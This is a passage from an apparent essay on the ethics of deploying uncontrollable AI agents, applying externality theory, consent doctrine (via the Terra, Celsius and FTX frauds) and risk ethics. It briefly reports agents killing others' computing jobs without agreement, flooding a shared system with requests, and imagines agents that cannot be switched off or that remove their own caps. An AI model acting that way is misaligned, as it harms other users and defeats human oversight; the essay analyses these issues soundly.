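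These results resemble the version of the example in which users harm one another. Each person gets their own helper, and the group does worse than if they had shared one. But much of the trouble came from agents doing too little, whereas Pigou worried about people doing too much of something because others bear the harm. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% to 25%.

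Some agents in the computing setting came closer to doing what he had in mind. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other people's computing jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. (Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.) Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An economist who counted only total value would therefore have to approve of some of the interference, though a libertarian would probably still object to having their job killed without their agreement.

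We also learn little about outsiders from the experiment, because almost everyone in it had an agent. The closest to outsiders were the routine patients who lost their appointments. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams against a coordinator, not against having no agents, so people might still be better off with badly coordinated agents than with none. The researchers' choice of scenarios may also partly explain the size of the clinic gap, since they kept those in which a single Claude Sonnet 5 agent could succeed about 80% of the time.

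The remedies are more worrying for uncontrollable services, because each required someone to change how the agents worked. Stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For the computing budget, an extra agent told to direct the others towards the most valuable work did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. For group orders, the researchers stopped agents from checking out until they had read their messages. This fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran the same cases without the change.

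The problems were fixable, but the fixes differed between settings, and the researchers developed them after seeing what went wrong. A deployer could add a rule about unread messages before launch, but it would be much harder to add a fix for a failure that nobody had seen yet.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a cleaner example of overuse. Researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Sending an extra request takes an agent almost no effort, and it mostly delays everyone else.

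### Costs that could spread through society

Other costs might reach people who never deal with an agent. In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) sets out a mathematical model of AI use with three externalities but doesn't measure any of them.

In the model, people who let AI do their thinking gradually lose the ability to work unaided. They also build up "cognitive debt", which is work they have produced with AI but couldn't reproduce or check themselves. Each person weighs the extra output now against the skills they will lose later, but ignores three effects on others:

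- **Systemic risk.** When many people rely on the same systems, errors hit them all at once. Each person's use makes such a crisis slightly more likely, and most of the loss falls on others.
- **Loss of a public good.** Everyone benefits from living among people who can spot an AI's mistakes, so each person who loses that ability makes the rest a little less safe.
- **An arms race.** Employers and customers judge people against average output. When some people use AI to produce more, the bar rises for everybody.

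Because people leave these effects out, they use AI more than would be best for society as a whole. Meng's corrective tax on each extra unit of use is the sum of the three:

tax = added expected crisis losses + lost capacity to check AI's work + pressure on others from the higher bar

In the model, people also judge the risk by how often crises have happened, so a long quiet period makes them rely on AI more. The real danger then grows while they think it is shrinking.

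The arms race bears most directly on the claim that nobody has to use the service. A human translator who refuses to use AI still competes with translators who do, and in Meng's model anyone whose output falls below the average incurs a penalty. But part of this harm may be a pecuniary externality, a loss that rivals suffer through lower prices. Pigou didn't count such losses, because buyers gain what the rivals lose.

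The conclusion that people use AI too much deserves little weight, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that each of the three effects is a cost. Meng also leaves out the possibility that people use AI to build their skills, and says it is an open question whether the trade-off is large in practice. The model does give a coherent account of how sensible people, each choosing freely, could end up relying on AI too heavily.

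### What an externality doesn't prove

Even a large externality doesn't show that a ban is right. When users' gains vary, banning the translation agent is better than leaving it unrestricted, because the ban avoids a loss of $50,000. But the ban is worse than the tax, which keeps the 250 uses that are worth their full cost.

A tax works only if someone pays it. An agent that nobody controls may not pay, and its deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. The authorities could try to tax the users instead, but only if they can find them.

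Regulators also make mistakes. Suppose people use an agent 1,000 times, and each use gains the user $100 but affects 300 outsiders. The case against the agent then holds only if each use costs each outsider more than about 33 cents. At 50 cents, a ban prevents a net loss of $50,000. At 30 cents, each use does $10 more good than harm, so a ban loses a net benefit of $10,000. Nobody can look up the cost to each outsider, and the collapse of cryptocurrency firms shows how much work it takes to trace losses to people who never opted in.

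Coase adds that officials face political pressure but no competition, and that general rules will sometimes apply to cases they don't fit. He thinks doing nothing will often be best, because regulation would cost more than the harm it prevented. Doing nothing, like following Thierer's advice to fix problems later, is riskier when nobody can stop the service.

A critic who counts the agent's harms to outsiders, such as junk email, also has to count its benefits to them. Pigou gives as many examples of such benefits as of harms, including lighthouses that guide ships whose owners never pay and lamps outside private houses that light the street. He thinks the most important example is scientific research. Suppose the translation agent publishes free glossaries, and each use improves them enough to bring outsiders $60 of benefits. Each use then brings $160 in benefits and $150 in costs, so the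 agent does slightly more good than harm.

Adding up costs and benefits can also excuse too much. If each user gained $200 instead of $100, and there were no glossaries, the agent would leave society $50,000 better off, but the same 300 outsiders would still lose $500 each. An economist who looked only at the total would have no objection, while a libertarian might object that nobody asked the outsiders.

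## Whether users knew what they agreed to in Terra, Celsius and FTX

Premise 2 of the libertarian argument is that users opt in voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Three cryptocurrency services that collapsed in 2022 are test cases for this premise. Terra was a blockchain with its own stablecoin, Celsius paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits, and FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Nobody had to use them, and their users lost tens of billions of dollars. Whether those users validly agreed to risk their money depends on what valid consent requires.

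### What makes consent valid

In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) describes a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser is a competent adult, and nobody coerces or manipulates her. She isn't acting out of ignorance or a mistaken belief, and she isn't drunk, exhausted, furious or short of time.

Feinberg admits that hardly anyone ever chooses like this, so he asks whether a choice is "voluntary enough". The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. If you are about to spread cherry jam on your toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell you but has no right to stop you. If you are about to put arsenic on your eggs, the friend should stop you and find out whether you know what it is.

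Ignorance undermines consent only when it affects the choice. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man trades his horse for a cow he wants only for breeding, and the cow turns out to be barren. His consent was defective because he would have refused if he had known. But being wrong about the future doesn't by itself make consent defective. Feinberg points out that if it did, nobody who lost a bet would have gambled voluntarily.

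Feinberg thinks sellers also have a duty to volunteer the facts about what they're selling that most buyers would care about, such as a leaky roof, but not to explain that water freezes in winter. Buyers with unusual concerns have to ask. He also quotes the legal scholar Anthony Kronman on a seller who deceives without lying. The seller says that an exterminator has inspected the house every six months for ten years, but leaves out that the exterminator found termites on the last visit.

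Finally, the chooser needs a tolerable alternative. *Freedom, Force and Choice* (Olsaretti, 1998) criticises Nozick's view that only wrongful threats make a choice forced. Olsaretti argues that a person acts non-voluntarily if she acts *because* she has no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on her well-being, not her tastes. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells Olsaretti's example of Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Daisy is free to leave but doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy lives in a city with a fence that nobody can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and would stay anyway.

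Colburn adds that a person's beliefs matter. A bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded acts non-voluntarily even if the gun is empty. Olsaretti accepts this point. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay raises the more basic objection that alternatives can be more or less acceptable, but Olsaretti needs a yes-or-no verdict. He is right, but courts and people who use Feinberg's sliding standard also have to draw a line somewhere.

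Most users of the three services probably had tolerable alternatives. Colburn argues that an option doesn't become unacceptable just because another one is far more attractive, so a saver who could earn 3% elsewhere wasn't forced to accept 20%. Someone whose national currency was collapsing might have had a better case for saying they were forced. The serious doubts about premise 2 concern what users knew.

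### How TerraUSD was supposed to stay at a dollar

Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, in 2018. The companies behind most large stablecoins hold assets such as government bonds, which they can sell to pay people who want their dollars back. Terraform's stablecoin, TerraUSD, relied instead on Luna, another token that Terraform had created. A smart contract let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, or the reverse. The contract destroyed the tokens it took in and created the tokens it paid out.

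Suppose TerraUSD slipped to 95 cents:

1. A trader buys one TerraUSD for 95 cents.
2. The trader swaps it for a dollar's worth of new Luna.
3. The trader sells the Luna and keeps five cents, minus fees.
4. The buying pushes up the price of TerraUSD, and each swap removes one from circulation, so traders repeat this until the price is back to a dollar.

Exchanging each TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna works only while people are willing to buy the Luna. The contract pays out a fiftieth of a Luna for each TerraUSD when Luna costs $50, but has to create a hundred when Luna costs one cent. Every new Luna dilutes the existing ones.

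Whether the swaps hurt Luna's price depends on whether investors saw them coming, as Liu, Makarov and Schoar explain in *Anatomy of a Run* (2023). A small example shows why. Suppose the whole Terra network is worth $100, and there are 10 Luna and 60 TerraUSD. An investor who forgets about the TerraUSD will value each Luna at $10. But the holders of TerraUSD can claim $60 of the $100 whenever they like, so each Luna is really worth

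(100 − 60) ÷ 10 = $4

Suppose a network worth $100 has 10 Luna and 60 TerraUSD, and each TerraUSD can be swapped for $1 of Luna. If the market already values Luna at $4, swapping all the TerraUSD creates 15 more Luna, and the price stays at $4 because 25 Luna now share the $100. If the market has been paying $10, the swaps drive the price down, and anyone who expects this will want to sell first. If there are more than 100 TerraUSD, the network isn't worth enough to pay $1 for each one.

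Judging by social media, many investors did treat the price of Luna as largely independent of the amount of TerraUSD.

### Why people wanted it

Most of the demand for TerraUSD came from Anchor, a savings and lending program that ran on Terra. Anchor paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while similar programs paid 2% or 3% on other stablecoins. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence.

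A bank pays its savers out of what borrowers pay the bank. Anchor charged borrowers according to a formula:

borrowing rate = 2% + 42% × (loans ÷ deposits)

Users would have had to borrow about two-thirds of all deposits at nearly 30% a year for this interest alone to cover the 19.5% paid on every deposit. Few people want to borrow at 30%, so Anchor also gave borrowers its own token, ANC, which they could sell. Liu and colleagues found that, after accounting for these tokens, the cost of borrowing was always lower than the return on deposits. Some users noticed this and borrowed from Anchor to deposit the money back into it. These circular loans made up at least 20% of lending and often as much as 60%.

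Anchor also earned rewards on the borrowers' collateral, but not enough to fill the gap. Terraform put $71 million into Anchor's reserve in July 2021, and a foundation set up to support TerraUSD added 510 million TerraUSD in February 2022. By April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, almost as much as the whole interest bill, which was about $6.4 million a day on 12 billion TerraUSD at 19.5% a year.

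Anchor's users could vote on its rules only if they held its token, ANC. In March 2022, ANC holders agreed to let the interest rate on deposits fall by up to 1.5 percentage points a month, starting in May. But they had a reason to keep the rate high, because they earned more when deposits grew.

### Three days in May

On 7 May 2022, two large wallets withdrew nearly 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. That evening Terraform moved 150 million out of the main pool where traders exchanged TerraUSD for other stablecoins, as part of a switch it had already planned. Within minutes, one of the two wallets sold 85 million in a single trade. Other large sellers followed, and the price fell to about 97.5 cents.

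Terraform bought TerraUSD to push the price back up, and together with the foundation it spent about $2.5 billion defending the price over the next few days. The recovery didn't last. Late on 9 May, the total value of Luna fell to that of TerraUSD. Many investors took this as a sign that the system no longer held enough value to back the stablecoin, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents.

The swap that was supposed to rescue TerraUSD then made things worse. As people swapped TerraUSD for Luna and sold it, Luna's price fell, so the contract had to create more Luna for each later swap. Between 11 and 13 May the supply of Luna rose from less than a billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to about a ten-thousandth of a cent. By then TerraUSD was worth less than 20 cents.

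Investors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first, so a run can grow even if nobody wants it to happen. Large investors could also see one another withdraw because the blockchain was public, which Liu and colleagues think made the run faster. They think it unlikely that a single attacker caused the collapse, but they can't say for certain that it was inevitable.

### Who got out

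The same public records allowed Liu and colleagues to see who lost money. They used 228 million Terra transactions from October 2020 to May 2022, along with trading data from 19 exchanges. They grouped wallets by how much each had in Anchor on 6 May, leaving out exchanges, large institutions and very small balances. In outline, they calculated each wallet's loss like this, using market prices at the time of each transfer:

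loss = 1 − (value left on 13 May + money taken out − money put in) ÷ value before the run

| TerraUSD in Anchor before the run | What the owners did | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | Left first, and had withdrawn nearly everything by the end of 12 May | 26% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Started almost two days later, and still had about half on 12 May | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 | Added money until 10 May, and still had about 80% on 11 May | 76% |

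Large investors lost far more in dollars. One who lost a quarter of $10 million lost $2.5 million, while a saver who lost 76% of $900 lost $684. But small investors lost a much larger share of their money, although they had the same information on the ledger. Some of them seem to have thought they were buying at a bargain price.

Among wallets of similar size, those that had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains tended to lose less, except in the group of the very largest wallets. Older wallets lost more, which is surprising if experience teaches people about risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that their owners may have been more committed to Terra, or may have remembered May 2021, when TerraUSD fell below a dollar and recovered.

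### What the public ledger left out

Anyone could look up the price of TerraUSD, the big withdrawals and the shrinking reserve, but the underlying records were much harder to understand because each smart contract stored them in its own way. Liu and colleagues, who are finance researchers, worked with two blockchain data companies to interpret them, which a saver with $900 in Anchor would not have done.

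The ledger also didn't show private deals. *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2025) says Kwon claimed that Terra's mechanism had restored the price in May 2021, when in fact the mechanism had failed and he had arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of TerraUSD. So the owners of those older wallets may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a recovery that Kwon had faked.

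Some of Terra's transaction records were fake too. Kwon said that Chai, a Korean payment app, processed billions of dollars of payments on Terra. Chai actually used ordinary payment networks, and Terraform copied the transactions onto the blockchain afterwards. A careful investor who checked the ledger would have seen what looked like real business.

So Terra isn't a clear example of users knowingly accepting a risk. The rule for swapping tokens was public, but Kwon lied about how well it had worked. He pleaded guilty in August 2025, and in December a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The judge said Kwon had repeatedly lied to everyday investors who trusted him with their life savings, according to Reuters' *TerraUSD creator Do Kwon sentenced to 15 years* (2025).

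### How ordinary crypto investors did

Terra's depositors may not have been typical. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, looked at small investors more broadly. It used data on downloads and daily use of more than 200 crypto trading apps in 95 countries, from August 2015 to December 2022. About three-quarters of users had downloaded an app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, and by the end of 2022 it cost less than that.

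The data didn't include users' purchases, so Cornelli and colleagues simulated them, assuming that each user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and $100 every month after that. On this assumption, the median user had invested $900 by December 2022 and lost $431 of it.

The figure is therefore an estimate of what people would have lost if they had behaved in a certain way. Some users will have downloaded an app and bought nothing, and others will have bought something worse than bitcoin. The estimate also depends on its end date, because bitcoin passed $100,000 two years later and people who held on could have made a profit.

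Cornelli and colleagues also found that in the days after Terra and FTX collapsed, holdings fell in the largest bitcoin wallets and rose in small ones. This resembles what happened in Anchor, but the changes were only a percent or two, and a large wallet can belong to an exchange that holds coins for thousands of customers.

None of this shows that the users' consent was defective. Apps gained users about two months after the price of bitcoin rose, so many people probably bought because they expected the price to keep rising. They were wrong, at least until 2024, but people can understand a bet and still lose it, so a critic of premise 2 has to show that users misunderstood the bet.

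### Celsius and FTX

It is easy to show that Celsius and FTX users did not know what they were agreeing to. Celsius told customers that it was safer than a bank, that they could withdraw their money at any time, and that they could earn up to 18% a year. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that Celsius also falsely claimed to have a $750 million insurance policy for deposits and to make no unsecured loans.

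Alex Mashinsky, the founder, also misled customers about CEL, the company's own token. Celsius spent hundreds of millions of dollars, some of it from customers' deposits, buying CEL to keep the price up. *Founder Of Celsius Sentenced To 12 Years For Fraud And Market Manipulation* (2025), from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, quotes the company's chief revenue officer telling Mashinsky privately that "the value was fake and was based on us spending millions". Mashinsky said publicly that he wasn't selling his CEL, but he made about $48 million by selling it.

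In June 2022, a month after Terra fell, Celsius stopped withdrawals. Hundreds of thousands of customers had $4.7 billion on the platform. Until then, Celsius's founder, Alex Mashinsky, had kept reassuring them while withdrawing $8 million of his own. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and admitted knowing that customers would take false comfort from his conduct (Fortune, 2024). A judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

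FTX collapsed that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had assured customers that their funds were safe while spending them on property, political donations and investments. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, writing that he had been "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank" (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

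Celsius and FTX customers had agreed to different things. Celsius customers knew they were lending out their cryptocurrency, but Mashinsky deceived them about the risk. In Feinberg's terms, their consent was defective because they had false beliefs about the background facts. Nobody had asked FTX customers to lend Bankman-Fried the money they left in their accounts, so they had not consented to that at all.

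### What users got back

At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried has argued that he could have repaid the customers in full. The appeals court thought this didn't matter, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, and upheld an order for him to forfeit $11 billion. The court's view seems right, because repaying customers would not mean they had agreed to let him use their money.

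FTX's bankruptcy plan, which a court approved in October 2024, promised nearly all customers the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, plus interest. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $17,000, but by October 2024 a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

By the end of 2024, Celsius's creditors had received about 60% of the value of their claims, measured at prices on the day of the bankruptcy. Mashinsky and two business partners agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the FTC's case.

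Terra's investors can expect much less from the criminal case. The court ordered Kwon to forfeit just over $19 million, about a twentieth of a cent for each dollar of the $40 billion investors lost. Any payment from that money has to wait until the forfeiture is final, as the Department of Justice explains in *United States v. Kwon, 23 Cr. 151 (PAE) (Terraform Labs Fraud)*. Victims can also make a claim in Terraform's separate bankruptcy case.

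### Fraud is already a wrong

A libertarian can fairly say that none of this counts against the consent argument. Mill asked for "undeceived" consent, and Nozick's minimal state exists partly to protect people from fraud. Customers of Celsius and FTX were deceived, so premise 2 was false and the argument does not apply to those services. The remedy is to enforce the law, as the courts did when they sentenced three founders to a total of 52 years in prison.

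This is a good reply, but it makes premise 2 harder to establish. In 2021, a satisfied Celsius customer looked exactly like a satisfied customer of an honest company. Using Celsius was still voluntary on the day it froze its customers' money, but the hundreds of thousands of sign-ups were no evidence that those people knew what they were doing.

Enforcement was also slow, even though prosecutors in all three cases could find a person who had lied. Police in Montenegro arrested Kwon ten months after the crash, for trying to use a fraudulent passport, and he wasn't sentenced for another two and a half years. Feinberg thinks fraud belongs in the criminal law because cancelling a contract doesn't threaten a swindler who has already fled with the money. Prison may deter other founders, but it doesn't repay the users who lost money.

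### When the risk is public but people don't understand it

If Terra had been honest, Kwon would have admitted that a trading firm rescued TerraUSD in 2021, nobody would have faked any payments, and the website would have linked to a full description of the swap and of Anchor's reserve. If people had still deposited their savings and the same run had happened, would they have consented to the risk?

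Mill would probably say that depositors who didn't fully understand the risks still gave valid consent, provided they had a clear warning. People sign mortgages and have operations without understanding all the details, and a rule that only experts may take risks would bar most people from such ordinary decisions. Feinberg would add that we must not demand a higher standard of consent just because we think a 19.5% yield isn't worth the danger, since that would substitute our judgment for the depositor's.

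But publishing a fact is different from giving a warning. A link to the smart contract can be accurate and still mislead depositors if the same website describes the coin as stable. Depositors needed a warning such as "Most of your interest comes out of a reserve that we keep topping up. If many people leave at once, your coins could become worthless within a week."

Some people would read a warning and still not take it in. Feinberg discusses someone who plans to start using heroin but knows the dangers only in a dim, abstract way. He thinks such knowledge isn't enough when the harm is so serious, and suggests that the person talk to addicts first. By the same standard, a one-line warning might be enough for someone who deposits $100, but not for someone who deposits everything she has.

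Even if Kwon had been honest, he might have struggled to write that warning, because he may not have recognized the danger himself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system was so complex that insiders had trouble seeing how much risk was building up.

### When the developers can't predict the service

Developers of an AI agent could easily be in this position. Suppose a developer launches a self-sovereign agent that invests people's savings. It picks its own investments and changes its strategy as it learns. The developer is honest and has tested it carefully, but doesn't know what it will do in a market unlike any it has seen.

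When nobody can say how safe an agent is, its developer can at least tell users that. A user who knows this doesn't falsely believe the agent is safe. She isn't deceived, and she may be happy to take the chance.

Whether a user's consent is good enough depends largely on how much she can lose. If she puts $50 into a separate wallet and the agent can't touch anything else, she knows she can lose at most $50, so she doesn't need to predict what the agent will do. If the agent controls all her savings and can borrow in her name, her losses have no obvious limit, and knowing that anything could happen doesn't tell her much about what she is accepting. The operator of Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent about $450,000 instead of $100, presumably knew that agents make mistakes, but may never have imagined one of that size.

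Someone might object that people do consent to things nobody can predict. The first patients to receive a new kind of operation can't know how it will go. But they usually know they might die, and they often accept this because they will probably die without it. A saver who fully understands that she could lose everything, for reasons nobody can foresee, may also go ahead, and on Feinberg's view we would have to let her.

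A hundred thousand savers probably did not all understand this. Feinberg argues that when people rarely do something knowingly but often do it by mistake, we may presume the next person is mistaken until we have checked. He warns that few cases are as clear as someone sprinkling arsenic on their eggs. Betting savings on an unpredictable agent is less clear, because some people like to gamble. Still, a deployer who sees people moving their life savings into the agent has good reason to ask whether they read the warning.

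Feinberg recommends formal procedures and cooling-off periods for agreements where a misunderstanding could do serious harm, and the deployer can build these in before launch. The agent could refuse large deposits for the first month, or ask new users what happens to their money if it makes a bad investment and turn away anyone who expects a refund. It could also cap how much each person can put in. If the agent can rewrite its own code and remove the cap, users need to know that.

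## Risks imposed on people who did not opt in

Even if every user of the translation agent understood it perfectly, the case for deploying it would still need premise 3, that the service infringes no third party's rights. That premise is hard to judge on launch day, because the agent hasn't harmed anyone yet and has only made some stranger slightly more likely to lose money to fraud. Whether that infringes the stranger's rights depends on whether people have rights against risks as well as against harms.

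It is hard to say when exposing someone to a risk violates their rights. If every risk of violating a right is itself a violation, nobody may drive, because any driver might hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the danger. If a risk violates no right until harm occurs, nobody may stop a drunk pilot from taking off over a town, and a pilot who happens to land safely has wronged no one.

### Small trespasses

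Nozick pictures a line around each person, which suggests that any crossing without permission is wrong, however slight. David Friedman, a libertarian economist, tests this idea in *The Machinery of Freedom*. Someone who fires a powerful laser at your front door clearly violates your rights. But if you alone decide what may touch your property, the strength of the beam shouldn't matter, so a neighbour whose lamp shines on the door violates your rights too. If only significant crossings count, somebody other than the owner has to decide which ones are significant.

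Friedman makes the same point about risk. You may surely stop a stranger from playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at your head. But if the revolver had a million chambers instead of six, the danger would be more like that of a passing plane crashing into your house, and few people think that every homeowner has the right to ground every plane.

Rothbard accepted that factory smoke is a form of aggression against the people who breathe it. Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, replies that the same principle would forbid driving a car or lighting a wood fire, however useful these are. Most people judge a risk by how likely and serious the harm is, how much the activity matters, and what a safer alternative would cost. Under an absolute ban on aggression, none of these factors would count.

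Peter Railton, who isn't a libertarian, argues in his 1985 essay *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that strictly enforcing natural property rights would close most of industry, because smoke crosses property lines. This conflicts with people's tendency to associate those rights with free enterprise. A follower of Locke could allow pollution and risk below some threshold, or allow them to anyone who pays for the damage. But the obvious reasons for choosing a particular threshold are about costs and benefits, and natural rights were supposed to hold regardless of those.

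On the strict view, a single junk email from the translation agent is a trespass on the recipient's computer, so premise 3 is false from the first day. So is an unsolicited job application a trespass on this view. A defender of the agent can fairly say that a test nobody passes doesn't count against the agent in particular, but then needs a different test.

### How much risk is too much

Nozick devotes a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to this problem. He asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking the risk is itself a violation. A cut-off probability might work, perhaps set lower for graver harms, but he finds it hard to imagine how a natural-rights theory could choose one in a principled way.

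A cut-off also gives different answers depending on what counts as one act. Suppose each use of the translation agent gives each of 300 outsiders a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500, and the cut-off for a loss of that size is one in a hundred. Each user is well below it. But if the uses are independent, the chance that a particular outsider loses money at least once in 1,000 uses is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

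None of the users exceeds the limit, but the deployer far exceeds it, although they are responsible for the same frauds. It seems right to hold the deployer to the larger figure, because launching the service is a single decision that covers every use. Oddly, this means popularity can make a permissible launch impermissible. With ten uses, the same agent would have stayed just under the limit.

Nozick has two main objections to letting people harm or endanger others without permission as long as they pay for the damage afterwards. The first is that people would live in fear. If strangers may break your arm whenever they can afford to compensate you, you will worry about it, and if nobody ever attacks you, nobody pays you for the worry. The second is that compensation gives the victim too little, because it only returns her to where she started, while the person who harmed her keeps all the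 gain. If he had needed her permission, she could have bargained for a share.

Nozick considers three rules for acts that only might cross a boundary. We could forbid the act, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Nozick notes that under the last rule, the exposed people could pool their payments and give the money to the eventual victims. But nobody could arrange payments for every small risk of daily life, and forbidding every risk would leave people able to do very little.

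His solution is to let people forbid some risky activities, provided they compensate those the ban disadvantages. In his example, a man with epilepsy wants to drive. He might drive for years without hitting anyone, but other people may forbid him because of the risk. Since driving is an ordinary and important part of life, they must compensate him, perhaps by helping to pay for other transport. They owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers.

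The deployer of the translation agent is somewhere between the two. Selling translations is an ordinary way to earn a living, but it isn't ordinary to use an agent that nobody can switch off, and the deployer could sell the same translations using one that has an off switch. Banning the uncontrollable agent would therefore probably require little or no compensation under Nozick's principle.

This is a large exception to premise 4, which says that no one may forbid an activity that infringes no one's rights. The man with epilepsy might never have infringed anyone's rights. Nozick goes further on pollution, where he thinks a society should presumably permit activities whose benefits exceed their costs, and that the best theoretical test is whether those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those who suffer. Pigou would have agreed with much of that. A libertarian who uses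 Nozick's chapters on exchange to oppose any regulation of a risky service is ignoring his chapter on risk.

### Practices that benefit everyone

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts by granting everyone a right not to be put at risk by others and then asks what can override it, rather than asking when a risk becomes large enough to violate a right. In a 2003 paper on ethical criteria of risk acceptance, he answers that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

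Driving can pass this test because the people it endangers also benefit from it. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads, and people who never drive still get deliveries and ambulances. Playing Russian roulette on strangers fails because the strangers get nothing from it.

Hansson's test can give a different result from a cost-benefit calculation. The version of the translation agent that publishes free glossaries does slightly more good than harm overall. But if its benefits and costs to outsiders both fall evenly on the same 300 people, each of them gains 20 cents and loses 50 every time someone uses it, so Hansson would say the agent doesn't work to their advantage.

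It is hard to decide how broadly to define the practice. A defender could say that the agent belongs to the general practice of technological innovation, which has given the 300 outsiders refrigerators and antibiotics, but nearly every invention would pass the test under a definition that broad. If the definition is narrow enough, even ambulances fail, because they endanger some pedestrians who never fall ill and so never benefit from them.

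One reasonable limit is to count a benefit only if people couldn't have it without the risk. Ambulances can't reach patients quickly without driving fast through towns, but a translation service can be useful even if someone is able to shut it down. A defender of uncontrollable services would therefore need to identify something that outsiders gain from the lack of control itself. For example, if a government wants to close a translation service because dissidents use it, other citizens might benefit from the government's inability to do so.

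### One complaint at a time

Contractualists ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a rule that permits the risk. T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject. He considers people's objections one at a time, so a thousand small complaints don't add up to a big one.

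Scanlon's test can be lenient to a service that spreads its losses over many people, because it compares individual complaints and doesn't add them together as an economist would. For a single use of the translation agent, each of the 300 outsiders can complain only of an expected loss of fifty cents, while the user would lose $100 if the rules forbade that use. However, the test applies to general rules, and a rule that permits the service permits all 1,000 uses. Under that rule each outsider expects to lose $500, five times what any user gains, so an outsider could reasonably reject it.

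The answer also depends on whether we compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a service exposes each of a million outsiders to a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is one. Beforehand (*ex ante*), each person can complain only about a tiny risk, which a moderate benefit might outweigh. But afterwards (*ex post*), someone has probably died, and no user's convenience outweighs that person's complaint.

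Judging risky activities by their outcomes seems to prohibit too much. Elizabeth Ashford points out that planes occasionally fall on people, and that a person killed on the ground has a far stronger complaint than a passenger who would have had to take the train if flights were banned. Scanlon, who favoured looking at outcomes in his book, replies that reasonable precautions can be enough, because avoiding every risk of serious harm would burden all of us too much. That sounds right, but this burden is spread over many activities and many people, and a critic may wonder whether the reply relies on adding up burdens across people after all.

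Judging a policy by each person's prospects seems to permit too much. For example, a programme might pick one citizen a year at random and perform fatal medical experiments on them. If the research saved enough lives, everyone's prospects would improve, including those of the people eventually picked. Johann Frick, who defends judging by prospects, answers in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we have to be able to justify each step when we take it. Once someone has been picked, the researchers can't justify the experiments to that person.

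Frick's answer works quite well for an ordinary online service. The company may launch because everyone's prospects look acceptable, but it has to step in when its agent targets a particular person. A deployer who has given up control can't step in. It would be strange if this made the launch easier to justify, so the deployer should probably have to justify the whole course of events in advance, including what happens when the agent has targeted someone and nobody intervenes.

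Judging a risk by the prospects of the people exposed to it also requires some idea of the probabilities. Aviation has a century of crash records for estimating them, but the deployer of a new kind of agent may not know whether an outsider's risk is one in a million or one in a thousand. An outsider could reasonably object to a rule that lets the deployer guess.

### Asking the public first

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that releasing a new technology is a social experiment, because some of its effects appear only when society uses it. He concludes that innovators should meet standards like those for experiments on humans, whereas Thierer starts from much the same observation and defends permissionless innovation. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) sets out sixteen conditions, including that experimenters should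 contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually, inform the people exposed, and be able and willing to stop.

Applying medicine's standard of informed consent to everyone a service affects would give each person a veto. A patient who refuses an operation decides only about her own body, whereas a resident who refuses to consent to a new bridge would decide for the whole town. A service that affected the whole world would need the consent of more than eight billion people. Vetoes can also keep existing dangers in place. If everyone had to agree to a new flood barrier, a single objector could leave the town exposed to floods.

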